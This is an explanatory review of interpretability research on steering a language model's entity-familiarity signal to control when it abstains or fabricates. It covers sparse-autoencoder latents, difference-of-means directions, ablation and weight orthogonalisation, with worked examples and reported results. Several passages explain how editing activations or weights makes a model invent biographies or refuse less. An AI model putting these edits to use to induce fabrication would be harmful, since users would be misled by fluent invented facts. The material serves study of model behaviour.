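# Steering a language model's entity-familiarity signal to control when it abstains

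## What is entity familiarity, and what does it mean to steer it?

Entity familiarity is how strongly a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, signal that it can recall facts about a name. Researchers can measure this signal and steer it, which means altering it while the model runs to change whether the model answers a question about the name or declines.

In this literature, an entity is any named person, work, place or thing that a question asks about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the paper that reported internal signals for recognising entities, uses as examples the basketball player LeBron James and an invented player named Wilson Brown. A question about LeBron James's birth date concerns a known entity, because he is famous and the text used to train large models mentions him constantly. The same question about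 Wilson Brown concerns an unknown entity. He is also a fabricated entity, the clearest kind of unknown, because there is nothing about him to know.

The model can answer either question or abstain from it:

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity (LeBron James) | Wanted, provided the date is right | Error: a needless refusal |
| Unknown entity (Wilson Brown) | Error: a fabrication | Wanted |

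A fabrication is a confident, invented answer, such as a precise birthday for a person who never existed. In a needless refusal, the model declines to answer a question it could have answered. A needless refusal caused by an experimenter's intervention is called a collateral refusal.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, define two rates. The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. If a model abstains on 70 of 100 questions about invented players and 10 of 100 about famous players, its abstention rate is 0.70 and its over-abstention rate is 0.10. Neither number means much alone, since a model that refused every question would score 1.0 on both, the best possible abstention rate and the worst possible over-abstention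 rate.

Abstention covers more than the words "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes a spectrum that includes partial cases, where a model disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. Experimenters who sort replies into answers and abstentions need a rule for such cases. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, count a reply as abstention when it gives no substantive answer because it declines, expresses uncertainty, claims inability or rejects the entity or the premise. Refusing a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon, is a different behaviour, although much of the method described below comes from research on it. Ferrando and colleagues use the term "knowledge refusal" to distinguish the two.

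### Recognition, knowledge and the habit of abstaining

Everyday talk about what a model "knows" runs together three things that can come apart.

Recognition depends only on the name. Something in the model's activations differs between "LeBron James" and "Wilson Brown", whatever the question asks about them. Recognition may be a matter of degree, since a name can appear in the training text millions of times, a few dozen times or never. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asks whether familiarity is a quantity that rises with an entity's popularity.

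A model can be familiar with an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. It might know LeBron James's birth date but not the name of his first dentist. A signal that tracked only his name would be equally strong for both questions, so it would not show that the model can't answer the second. Conversely, a model that has never seen a film's title can still correctly guess that the film is in English. This makes it hard to define a "known" entity. Ferrando and colleagues asked models for several attributes of each entity, such as a film's director. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess or an unlucky choice of attributes can lead to the wrong label.

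A model with the habit of abstaining tends to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing when it encounters an unfamiliar name. A base model has little reason to learn this habit, because it is trained only to continue text, and the likeliest continuation of "Wilson Brown was born in" is a place or a year. Developers teach the habit when they fine-tune the base model into a chat assistant. Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, mentions training data that encourage refusals for this purpose. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that many influential benchmarks grade answers simply as right or wrong, which rewards guessing over abstaining. So a model can have a clear familiarity signal and still answer every question. Brzezinka makes a similar distinction between familiarity inside the model and the policy that turns it into abstention.

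Familiarity steering tries to change whether a model recognizes an entity. It does not add facts to the model, such as Wilson Brown's birth date, or erase facts the model has stored, such as LeBron James's birth date. If training has not taught the model to abstain, strengthening its "unfamiliar" signal may not make it do so.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no computing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back, which is how earlier layers affect later ones.

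Suppose the vector held only two numbers. A token might start at (0, 1); the first layer adds (2, 1) and the second adds (1, 4), which gives (3, 6). Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights that Itai and colleagues study, does the same addition with 2,560 numbers per token across 36 layers.

Ferrando and colleagues read the stream at the entity token, the last token of the name, because the model has processed the whole name by then. Other researchers read it at the end of the question. The rest of this section uses made-up vectors for the stream at the entity token in some middle layer. Wilson Brown has (3, 6), a second invented player has (7, 4), LeBron James has (1, 1), and another famous player has (3, 1).

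A direction is a vector that researchers use as an axis. If the direction has length 1, an activation's position along it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For d = (0.6, 0.8), Wilson Brown's activation is at 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.6, and LeBron James's is at 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4. The second invented player is at 7.4 and the second famous one at 2.6. The invented names are higher along d than the famous ones, so position along d is a familiarity signal, meaning a pattern in the activations that differs between known and unknown entities. The sign is a convention. High means unfamiliar here but familiar in Brzezinka, so a plus in one paper can correspond to a minus in another.

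The simplest way to get such a direction is to subtract one group's average from the other's, which gives a difference-of-means direction. The two invented players average (5, 5) and the two famous ones average (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses an earlier version of the idea, subtracting the activations for a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one for love and one for hate.

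The weakness of the method is that any difference between the two groups ends up in the result. If all the questions about famous players happened to be long and all those about invented players short, d would partly measure length. Itai and colleagues therefore build matched pairs from one template: "Who wrote the novel" followed by *Pride and Prejudice* in one question and by *Starlight Reverie*, a fictional title, in the other. Experimenters can also sort questions by the model's reply instead of by the entity. The average over questions the model declined, minus the average over questions it answered, gives an abstention direction, and nothing guarantees that this coincides with d. (Itai and colleagues use "abstention direction" more loosely, for a contrast between questions that should and should not lead to abstention. In the novel example that amounts to fictional against real titles.)

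A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labelled entities. It is a small, separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation value that changes with the input. Training penalises the squared error of the approximation and, to keep the sums short, the number of latents in use. In the SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues use, each latent also has a threshold, and any value below it becomes zero.

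In two dimensions, a dictionary might hold four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The SAE could write Wilson Brown's (3, 6) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1), and the other invented player's (7, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (1, 0). The famous players need only the first two directions. (1, 1) is 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and (3, 1) is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). The third latent is then active on both invented names and inactive on both famous ones, so a researcher comparing latents across the two groups would identify it as an "unknown entity" latent. Its value for Wilson Brown is 5, while his activation's extent along the same direction is 6.6, because the dictionary's directions overlap and the (0, 1) latent accounts for part of the vector. The latent's direction equals the difference-of-means direction in this example, but in a real model the two methods can return different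 vectors.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d the direction and α the dose. A dose of 5 moves LeBron James's activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), which extends 6.4 along d, close to the invented players. A dose of −5 moves Wilson Brown's from (3, 6) to (0, 2), which extends 1.6 along d, within the range of the famous players. Later layers process the edited vector like any other. The same formula applies to an SAE latent, because raising the latent's value by α adds α times its direction to the rewritten activation.

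The size of a dose depends on the length of d. One unit of the raw difference (3, 4) equals five units of the normalised direction, so Itai and colleagues give the two multipliers different names. The natural range is the range of values that occur on ordinary, unedited inputs. For the four players in the made-up example, it runs from 1.4 to 7.4 along d. A dose of 20 would move LeBron James's activation to 21.4, nearly three times the highest natural value. Che and Li warn that such a large edit may trigger later computations that the model does not ordinarily use. The experimenter also has to choose a layer and a set of tokens to edit. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, edit the entity token and the tokens that close the user's instruction.

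Removing a direction is a different edit. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) names it, under the title of directional ablation, alongside addition as one of two popular methods. The edit subtracts whatever extent the activation already has along d, so that nothing remains:

x_new = x − (x·d)d

For Wilson Brown, x·d is 6.6, and ablation changes the activation to (−0.96, 0.72), whose extent along d is zero. Addition shifts every input's extent by the same amount, whereas ablation sets every input's extent to zero. The famous players in this example have an average extent of 2, so removing an "unknown" signal is a different operation from making a name look familiar. Che and Li use an edit that sets the extent to a chosen value q by adding (q − x·d)d. With q = 2, Wilson Brown's activation becomes (0.24, 2.32), which matches the famous players' average along d and leaves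 the component perpendicular to d unchanged.

All these edits happen at run time. They can apply to one layer and one token, and the experimenter can switch them off for the next question. Weight orthogonalisation instead removes d permanently by changing the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer adds to the stream. It replaces each row r of every matrix that writes to the stream with r − (r·d)d, which is perpendicular to d. If d is (0.6, 0.8), a layer that would have added (2, 1) now adds (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with d is zero. No layer can write along d for any token in any prompt, so the edit is equivalent to ablation everywhere. Anyone who downloads the edited model gets its altered behaviour without running extra code.

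Steering offers a way to control fabrication without retraining the model. An invented drug interaction or court case can do harm because it reads as fluently as a true one, and a user would usually be better off if the model admitted ignorance. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do this, but Wen and colleagues report that it can also teach the model to refuse questions it could answer. With steering, an operator could raise the dose for a medical service and lower it for a trivia game. Steering is also useful to researchers, because changing a signal and watching the replies tests its role more directly than noticing that the two vary together. But subtracting the direction instead of adding it will push the model towards inventing Wilson Brown's birthday rather than admitting ignorance about him, and anyone who holds the weights can do either.

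## How is the familiarity signal found inside a model?

To find their signal, Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by whether a model could answer questions about them. They then ran the model on names from both groups and searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for latents that activate on one group but not the other. Their paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, and later studies have reused its labels, latents or method.

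### Sorting the names

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, along with a few attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete it. They checked the completions with a fuzzy string match, which tolerates small differences in spelling. As noted earlier, they labeled an entity known if the model got two or more attributes right and unknown if it got none right.

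The labels depend on the model as well as the entity. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, can fail on a song that the larger Gemma 2 9B gets right, so the song is labeled unknown only for the smaller model. Half of the sorted entities were used to search for latents, 10% to choose settings, and 40% for testing.

### Scoring the latents

For the Gemma models, the search used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs covering every layer. The researchers ran the model on each name and computed, in every layer, the value of every latent at the entity token. A latent fires when its value is above zero. Its separation score for unknown entities is

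s = f_unknown − f_known

where f_unknown is the share of unknown entities on which it fires and f_known is the share of known ones. A latent that fires on every unknown name and no known name scores 1, and a latent that fires equally often on both groups scores 0. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known entities.

Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on players, films, songs and cities and kept the lowest of the four scores, because a latent could score well on players, for example, for reasons specific to players. They also dropped any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, because a latent that fires that often probably responds to something broader than names. From the remaining latents in all layers, they chose the one with the highest minimum score.

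The numbers in the following example are invented. Each cell shows the share of unknown entities minus the share of known ones.

| Invented latent | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Minimum | Fires on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| B | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
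| C | 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.55 | 6% |

The method picks latent B. Latent A is the best detector of unknown players and has a higher average than B, but it barely separates known from unknown cities. Latent C has the best minimum but fails the filter, and it may respond to any rare word.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the search found a known-entity latent at layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent at layer 15. The unknown-entity latent fires on slightly altered names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and the known-entity latent fires on the real names.

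### Where the signal is strongest

Separation scores in Gemma 2 2B climb through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best minimum score across the four entity types (players, films, songs and cities) also rises towards the middle of the network. The latents that work for all four types are in the middle layers, while those in the early layers are weaker and tend to work for only one. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One plausible reason is that a name usually spans several tokens, and the model uses its early layers to combine their information at the last token.

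They then tested the chosen latents on 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. If the latents track what a model can recall, these titles should activate the unknown-entity latent but not the known-entity latent.

| Model | Unknown-entity latent fires | Known-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
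| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity latent missed almost half the songs. This may be partly because a new song's title can match an older song's or be an everyday phrase. Ferrando and colleagues concede that some titles may overlap with the training text.

The researchers also considered whether a "known" latent might only reflect that the last token was expected, since the words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another ("12 Angry" leads to "Men"). On ordinary web text, they compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the token. The correlations were negligible, at most 0.067. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents did tend to be somewhat less predictable than average, but predictability alone could not explain when the latents fired.

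### How well the signal sorts new names

A search through every latent in every layer can overstate how well the best one works, because some latents will separate one sample of names by luck. Che and Li tested the two published latents on 800 entities from the part of the data that Ferrando and colleagues had held back, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The known-entity latent reached 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745.

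If a detector only fires or doesn't fire, its AUROC equals (1 + s)/2, where s is its separation score, so an AUROC of 0.745 corresponds to a separation score of 0.49. On 400 questions about unknown entities, Che and Li found that the unknown-entity latent's score before thresholding had a median of 4.8 and ranged from −8.0 to 31.7, which means that some unknown names do not activate it. Although this latent is the weaker detector, it is the one that strongly raises abstention when researchers steer with it.

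In the workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. The signal again peaked in the middle layers. The best single latent, at layer 31, reached an AUROC of 0.814 across entity types (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). A linear probe, which is a classifier that learns one weight for each entry of the residual stream from labelled examples, reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and a difference-of-means direction reached 0.859.

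The intervals are wide and overlap, and Vicentino concludes that the latent and the two simpler detectors are statistically indistinguishable. These results therefore provide no evidence that an SAE detects familiarity better than a classifier that takes seconds to fit. The SAE's advantage is that a researcher can look up what else activates a latent. Training the SAE requires no labels, but choosing a latent from its dictionary does require them.

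An AUROC also depends heavily on which names the detector has to tell apart. Invented names are easier to detect than real names the model doesn't know. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports close to perfect detection of invented names in Gemma 2 2B, and Brzezinka's earlier study of Polish models separated invented names from well-known ones with AUROCs between 0.95 and 1.00. The lower AUROCs from Che and Li and from Vicentino are for the harder task of separating names by whether the model can answer questions about them.

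### Is familiarity a matter of degree?

The labelling rule makes every entity either known or unknown, so it can't be used to test whether the signal has degrees. Brzezinka built a dataset to test this, described in a 2026 preprint that was still under review. It contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided evenly among ten popularity bands based on Polish Wikipedia page views. Another 240 names are invented but follow the rules of Polish word formation and have about the same token lengths as the real ones.

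Brzezinka tested 12 chat models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. He gave each model a one-sentence question asking who or what an entity was, and recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before any answer. For each model, he trained a linear probe to tell names in the three most popular bands from invented names, and scored each name with a probe that had not been trained on it. The main test was whether the probe's score rose steadily with popularity across all ten bands. He measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more popular entity always gets the higher score and 0 if popularity makes no difference.

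| Model family | Training | Correlation with popularity (model size in billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish from the start | 0.35 (1.5), 0.43 (4.5), 0.44 (7), 0.57 (11) |
| PLLuM | Existing models trained further on Polish text | 0.29 (4), 0.36 (8), 0.28 (12) |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 0.09 (4), 0.09 (12) |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 0.08 (1.7), −0.005 (4), 0.11 (14) |

In the Polish-adapted models the correlation lies between 0.28 and 0.57, and in the others it never exceeds 0.11. All 12 probes learned from popular names, which biases their scores towards popularity. Because they all share this bias, it can't explain why only some of them show a gradient. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since the correlation stays near zero in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

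Comparing models before and after Polish training gives the clearest evidence. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo to 0.28 in the 12-billion-parameter PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in PLLuM's 8-billion-parameter version. The architecture and tokeniser stayed the same, so the extra Polish text probably caused the increase. The comparison across families is weaker evidence than its 12 models suggest, because models from one family share most of their training data. Brzezinka estimates that the effective sample is closer to four.

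Popularity on Wikipedia is a proxy here for how often a name occurred in the training text, which cannot be observed for most models. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) checks this proxy for OLMo, whose training text is public, and reports that the number of times an entity's names occur in the text correlates strongly with its Wikipedia popularity. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple linear representations of facts form in a model's activations once the terms involved pass a certain average frequency in the training data. The quality of those representations can be used to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurs in that data.

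The training data for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may have included too little about minor Polish writers for Polish page views to track the models' exposure to them. If so, the flat results for these models don't show that familiarity in them is all or nothing. Entities from languages well represented in their training data could give a different result, but Brzezinka didn't test any.

In models whose familiarity signal rose with an entity's popularity, the accuracy of answers rose too. Brzezinka collected five answers per real entity from the largest model in each family and had another language model judge them. Bielik's 11-billion-parameter model got 6% right in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular. Popularity could influence both the signal and accuracy, but the probe's score still helped predict errors after he controlled for page views and subject area (p = 0.013).

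### Could spelling explain it?

Spelling alone might distinguish real names from invented ones, regardless of what the model remembers. Brzezinka trained classifiers only on spelling, and the best, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.786. Length and token count reached at most 0.61. His probes on the largest model of each family reached between 0.859 (Qwen3) and 0.934 (Bielik).

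So the activations hold information that spelling doesn't, though less than one would infer from the probes' scores alone. Measured from 0.5, spelling alone gets between two-thirds and four-fifths as far as the probes do. Brzezinka grants that he can't fully rule out that the probes rely on how natural a name looks. The Qwen3 result is consistent with that concern, since its probe scores 0.859 at separating real names from invented ones but hardly distinguishes famous athletes from those whose pages get few readers.

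This objection applies less to Ferrando and colleagues' work, because their unknown entities are real and have real names. Obscure names may still look different from famous ones, for instance because more of them come from languages that were rare in the model's training data. The post-cutoff songs are a useful check on this too, since new songs have titles much like old ones.

The wording of the question matters less. For an earlier set of names, Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and kept the names the same. Probes trained in one language kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC in the other. When he also tested on names the probes had never seen, those for the Bielik models kept 98 to 100% and those for the two Gemma-4 models kept 74 to 93%.

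### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the labels affect every accuracy figure. Requiring two right answers guards against lucky guesses, but less well for films than for players, because Ferrando and colleagues list six attributes for films and three for players. A model that knew nothing and had an independent 20% chance of guessing each attribute would get at least two right for about 10% of players and 34% of films. The actual guessing rates are unknown, but lucky guesses probably affect the film labels more.

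The opposite error occurs when the model's training data covered an entity but not the facts in the test. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides subjects into three bands by Wikipedia page views and sorts the model's answers into correct recall and hallucination. Correct recall accounts for 5% of cases in the least popular band and only 52% in the most popular. Another 14% in the top band are errors based on things the model does associate with the subject, such as giving the city where a famous person made their career as their birthplace. A familiarity signal would not warn of these errors, because the subject is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues reduce this mislabeling by counting an entity as unknown only if every answer about it is wrong.

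A label can also depend on which name the question uses. Che and Li compared 500 pairs of questions that differed only in the entity's name, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and the same question about "BFP4F". With the common name, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher and the known-entity latent was more active. The entity is the same in both questions, so the latent responds to the name.

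Che and Li's figures of 0.874 and 0.745 may overstate how well the latents would sort the unfiltered mix of names in users' questions. They use labels from Ferrando and colleagues' rule, which discards entities with exactly one right answer, and these are likely to be the borderline cases that a detector would find hardest. Wrong labels usually have the opposite effect, lowering a detector's measured accuracy because some of its correct predictions are counted as errors.

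Brzezinka's labels are unambiguous because each name is either real or invented. But they only record whether an entity exists, and a model can recognize a real name without having any usable facts about the entity. Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model answered mostly correctly for only 7 of 240 real entities, although its probe distinguished real names from invented ones fairly well. When Brzezinka used the probes to predict wrong answers instead, the AUROC was 0.764 for Bielik, 0.722 for PLLuM and 0.914 for Qwen3, though the Qwen3 figure depends on those 7 entities. The AUROC for Gemma-4 was only 0.409, but Gemma-4 is the only one of the four models that declines questions, and the judge counted most of its refusals as correct answers.

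A signal that takes the question into account has to be read after it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one at the last token before the answer in Gemma 2B, an older chat model than Gemma 2 2B. Among the questions the model tried to answer, they searched for latents whose values differed between right and wrong answers. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to words about undisclosed or undetermined matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

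## What happens when the signal is turned up or down?

Turning up an "unknown entity" latent makes a chat model decline most questions about unfamiliar names, and sometimes questions about famous ones too. Pushing the signal the other way can make the model invent a biography for someone who never existed. Ferrando and colleagues reported both effects. In 2026, Che and Li repeated part of their experiment on a larger sample, and Brzezinka measured the effect at different steering strengths in a newer model.

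### The original experiment

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version of Gemma 2 2B but steered the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to abstain. The SAEs' directions came from the base model, so they were not guaranteed to affect a behavior that fine-tuning added later.

The researchers rewrote the unfinished sentences from their dataset as questions and selected 100 about unknown entities from the held-out part. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase from a list, such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". They then asked the model the questions again while adding a latent's direction at the entity token and every later token in the prompt. They did not edit the reply tokens, so any change in the reply came from the edited prompt.

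The length of the added vector was chosen on a separate validation set, from between 400 and 550, which is about twice the length of the residual stream vector in the layers concerned. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and the added vector has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. Their sum has length √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. Gemma models rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, which shrinks the original part to 1/2.24, or about 45%, of its former size. Later layers therefore receive what the model had computed about the name at less than half strength, alongside a component along the latent's direction that is twice as large.

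With no edit, the model abstained on some questions about every entity type. Raising the unknown-entity latent increased abstention to almost 100% for all four types, while raising the known-entity latent reduced abstention slightly. In individual examples, raising the unknown-entity latent made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, and raising the known-entity latent made it invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before the edit.

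An edit this large might disturb the model regardless of its direction. To check this, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the abstention counts beside the other bars. Their text doesn't give numbers for this baseline, and ten latents are a small sample from a dictionary of thousands.

Repeating one question at 13 doses of the unknown-entity latent shows how much the dose matters. The question is where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. He is in the paper's basketball data, but Gemma 2 2B doesn't know him.

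| Dose | The model's reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin |
| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | It has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | It couldn't find anything about a player of that name |
| 500 | It takes the question to be about Leo Barnhorst, "a professional soccer player" |
| 600 | It is unable to give details of his birthplace |
| 700 | After a stray character, it asks for the correct spelling of the name |
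| 800 to 1,000 | After stray characters, it talks about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart |
| 1,100 | A fragment linking Leo Barnhart with baseball |
| 1,200 | Half a word, then an apology for having no access to real-time information |

At a dose of 100 the fabrication becomes vaguer, and from 200 the model abstains. The reply at 500 is an exception, although that dose is inside the range the researchers chose. It neither gives a birthplace nor admits ignorance, and it puts a basketball player in the wrong sport. Above 600 the text starts to break down. One question is only an illustration, but a scoring rule has to classify replies like the one at 500.

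### Taking the direction out of the weights

Ferrando and colleagues also applied weight orthogonalisation to the unknown-entity direction. The resulting model abstained far less often than the original on the 100 questions.

Steering strongly towards "unknown" shows that adding a large amount of the direction changes the model's replies. Orthogonalisation removes the direction instead, so a drop in abstention means that something the model normally writes along it contributes to its usual abstentions. The drop is therefore better evidence than the steering result that the direction matters in normal use.

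It does not show that the contribution comes from recognising the name, because the edit also covers the rest of the question and the reply as the model writes it. A model might use the same direction for other purposes, such as wording its refusals. Che and Li's results illustrate how much the reach of an edit can matter. They used a different direction in Gemma 2 2B, fitted to separate prompts that instruct the model to refuse from prompts that instruct it to answer. Removing the activation's component along that direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals on 100 prompts by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

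### Weaker effects in larger models

The same experiment gave similar but weaker results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the unknown-entity latent increased abstention, and removing its direction from the weights decreased it. Raising the known-entity latent did not reduce abstention.

Llama's chat version already abstains on a large share of questions about unknown entities, which leaves little room for an increase. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also ran the edits on 100 questions about known entities. An increase is easier to see there, but it is also an unwanted side effect, because the model is refusing questions about entities it knows.

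Three models are too few to establish that the effect shrinks with model size, and they also differ in other ways. The Llama latents come from a different SAE suite, LlamaScope, and a latent that captures the familiarity signal less well would steer less strongly regardless of the model's size. The almost complete abstention most often associated with the method occurred in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the three models.

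### The 2026 re-run

Che and Li steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the same unknown-entity latent, at the same tokens, on 400 questions about unknown entities. They used a steering strength of 400, the bottom of the published range. Abstention rose from 132 of 400 replies (33.0%) to 316 (79.0%), an increase of 46.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40.5 to 51.5). It rose by at least 42 points for each of the four entity types.

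The unedited model answered 268 questions. With the edit, it abstained on 197 of them, about three-quarters, and still answered the other 71. It also answered 13 questions on which the unedited model had abstained.

Che and Li also sorted the abstentions by the reason the model gave.

| Reason given | Unedited | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unknown or uncertain | 52 | 116 |
| The entity doesn't exist or the premise is false | 43 | 105 |
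| The model lacks access or ability | 29 | 79 |
| Plain refusal | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 132 | 316 |

Steering at least doubled each kind of abstention but hardly changed their proportions. Uncertainty accounts for 39% of abstentions without steering and 37% with it, and denial of the entity accounts for 33% in both cases. Steering seems to make the model abstain more often in the ways it already did, instead of making it repeat one stock sentence. This favours the method, because an operator would learn little about familiarity from steering that only triggered a fixed phrase.

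The dose is still very large for this latent. At the entity token, it raises the latent's score to about 118, nearly four times the highest value Che and Li observed on 400 unedited questions. They found that a dose within the natural range barely changes abstention.

### Why the scoring rule matters

The re-run's 79.0% is well below the original experiment's almost 100%. The lower dose and the new questions may explain part of the difference. Che and Li could measure how much of it was due to scoring because they scored the same replies in two ways.

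| Scoring rule | Unedited | Steered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original keyword rule | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 369 of 400 (92.3%) | 59.8 points |
| Language-model judge | 132 of 400 (33.0%) | 316 of 400 (79.0%) | 46.0 points |

The keyword rule looks for phrases that usually accompany an abstention. The judge is a separate language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, which reads the question, a reference answer and the reply, then assigns the reply to one of six categories. The four categories in the table of reasons count as abstention. The other two are for substantive answers and for replies that fit nowhere else. The judge is instructed to classify a reply as a substantive answer if it gives one, even if it also contains language of abstention, so a hedged guess counts as an answer.

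If a steered model says it has no access to real-time information but then names a city, the keyword rule counts the reply as an abstention because it contains a listed phrase, while the judge counts it as an answer. The keyword rule could also count a garbled reply as an abstention if it happens to contain a listed phrase, whereas the judge can label it "other". The keyword rule can also miss abstentions, such as when a model denies that a song exists in words that are not on the list.

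On the unedited model, the keyword rule and the judge give totals that differ by only 2 replies in 400, so a researcher who compared them only there might have concluded that the rule was good enough. Similar totals can also hide errors that cancel out. Under steering, the difference grows to 53 replies. Because the error depends on the intervention, subtracting the baseline does not remove it, and here it makes the effect look 30% larger than the judge's figure.

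The judge also makes mistakes. Two people labelled 574 responses without knowing which came from steered runs, and against their labels the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on abstention. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real abstentions the judge identifies and the share of other replies it correctly leaves out. If both shares were 0.94 here, the true abstention rates would be about 31% before steering and 83% after it, which is still well below 92.3%. The two people agreed on only 89% of the six-way labels, so some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the categories rather than the judge.

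An abstention rate near one-third, measured on 100 questions, has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. When Che and Li drew a second set of 400 questions from the same pool for another experiment, the unedited model abstained on 37.0% of them, against 33.0% in the re-run. The rise under the unknown-entity latent is far larger than the 9-point margin. The slight fall that Ferrando and colleagues saw under the known-entity latent is harder to judge from 100 questions, although using the same questions before and after the edit removes some of the sampling noise.

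### Dose and response in Gemma-4

Brzezinka studied how abstention changes between the extremes, using Gemma-4-12B because it already abstains on some questions. His steering test used an earlier dataset than the popularity-graded one, with 42 well-known athletes, 42 real but obscure athletes, and 42 invented athletes.

He used a difference-of-means direction from layer 30 rather than an SAE. He took the average activation at the last token of the questions about well-known athletes, subtracted the average for the obscure and invented athletes combined, and scaled the result to length 1. Adding this direction should make every athlete look famous to the model, and subtracting it should make every athlete look unfamiliar.

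The dose is relative to the size of the activation:

x_new = x + α · rms(x) · d

Here rms(x) is the length of the activation divided by about 62, the square root of the 3,840 entries in Gemma-4-12B's residual stream. A dose of 8 adds a vector about 13% as long as the activation, and a dose of −24 adds one about 39% as long in the opposite direction. Both are much smaller than the edit in the 2024 experiment, which was about twice as long as the activation. But Brzezinka applied his doses at every token position, including each token of the reply, so the total disturbance is not directly comparable.

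He ran 5,040 generations across 13 doses, always taking the model's most likely next token. To detect abstentions, he searched the Polish replies for a list of marker phrases. The model abstained on the following shares of questions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group (42 athletes each) | No edit | Dose +8 (more familiar) | Dose −24 (less familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
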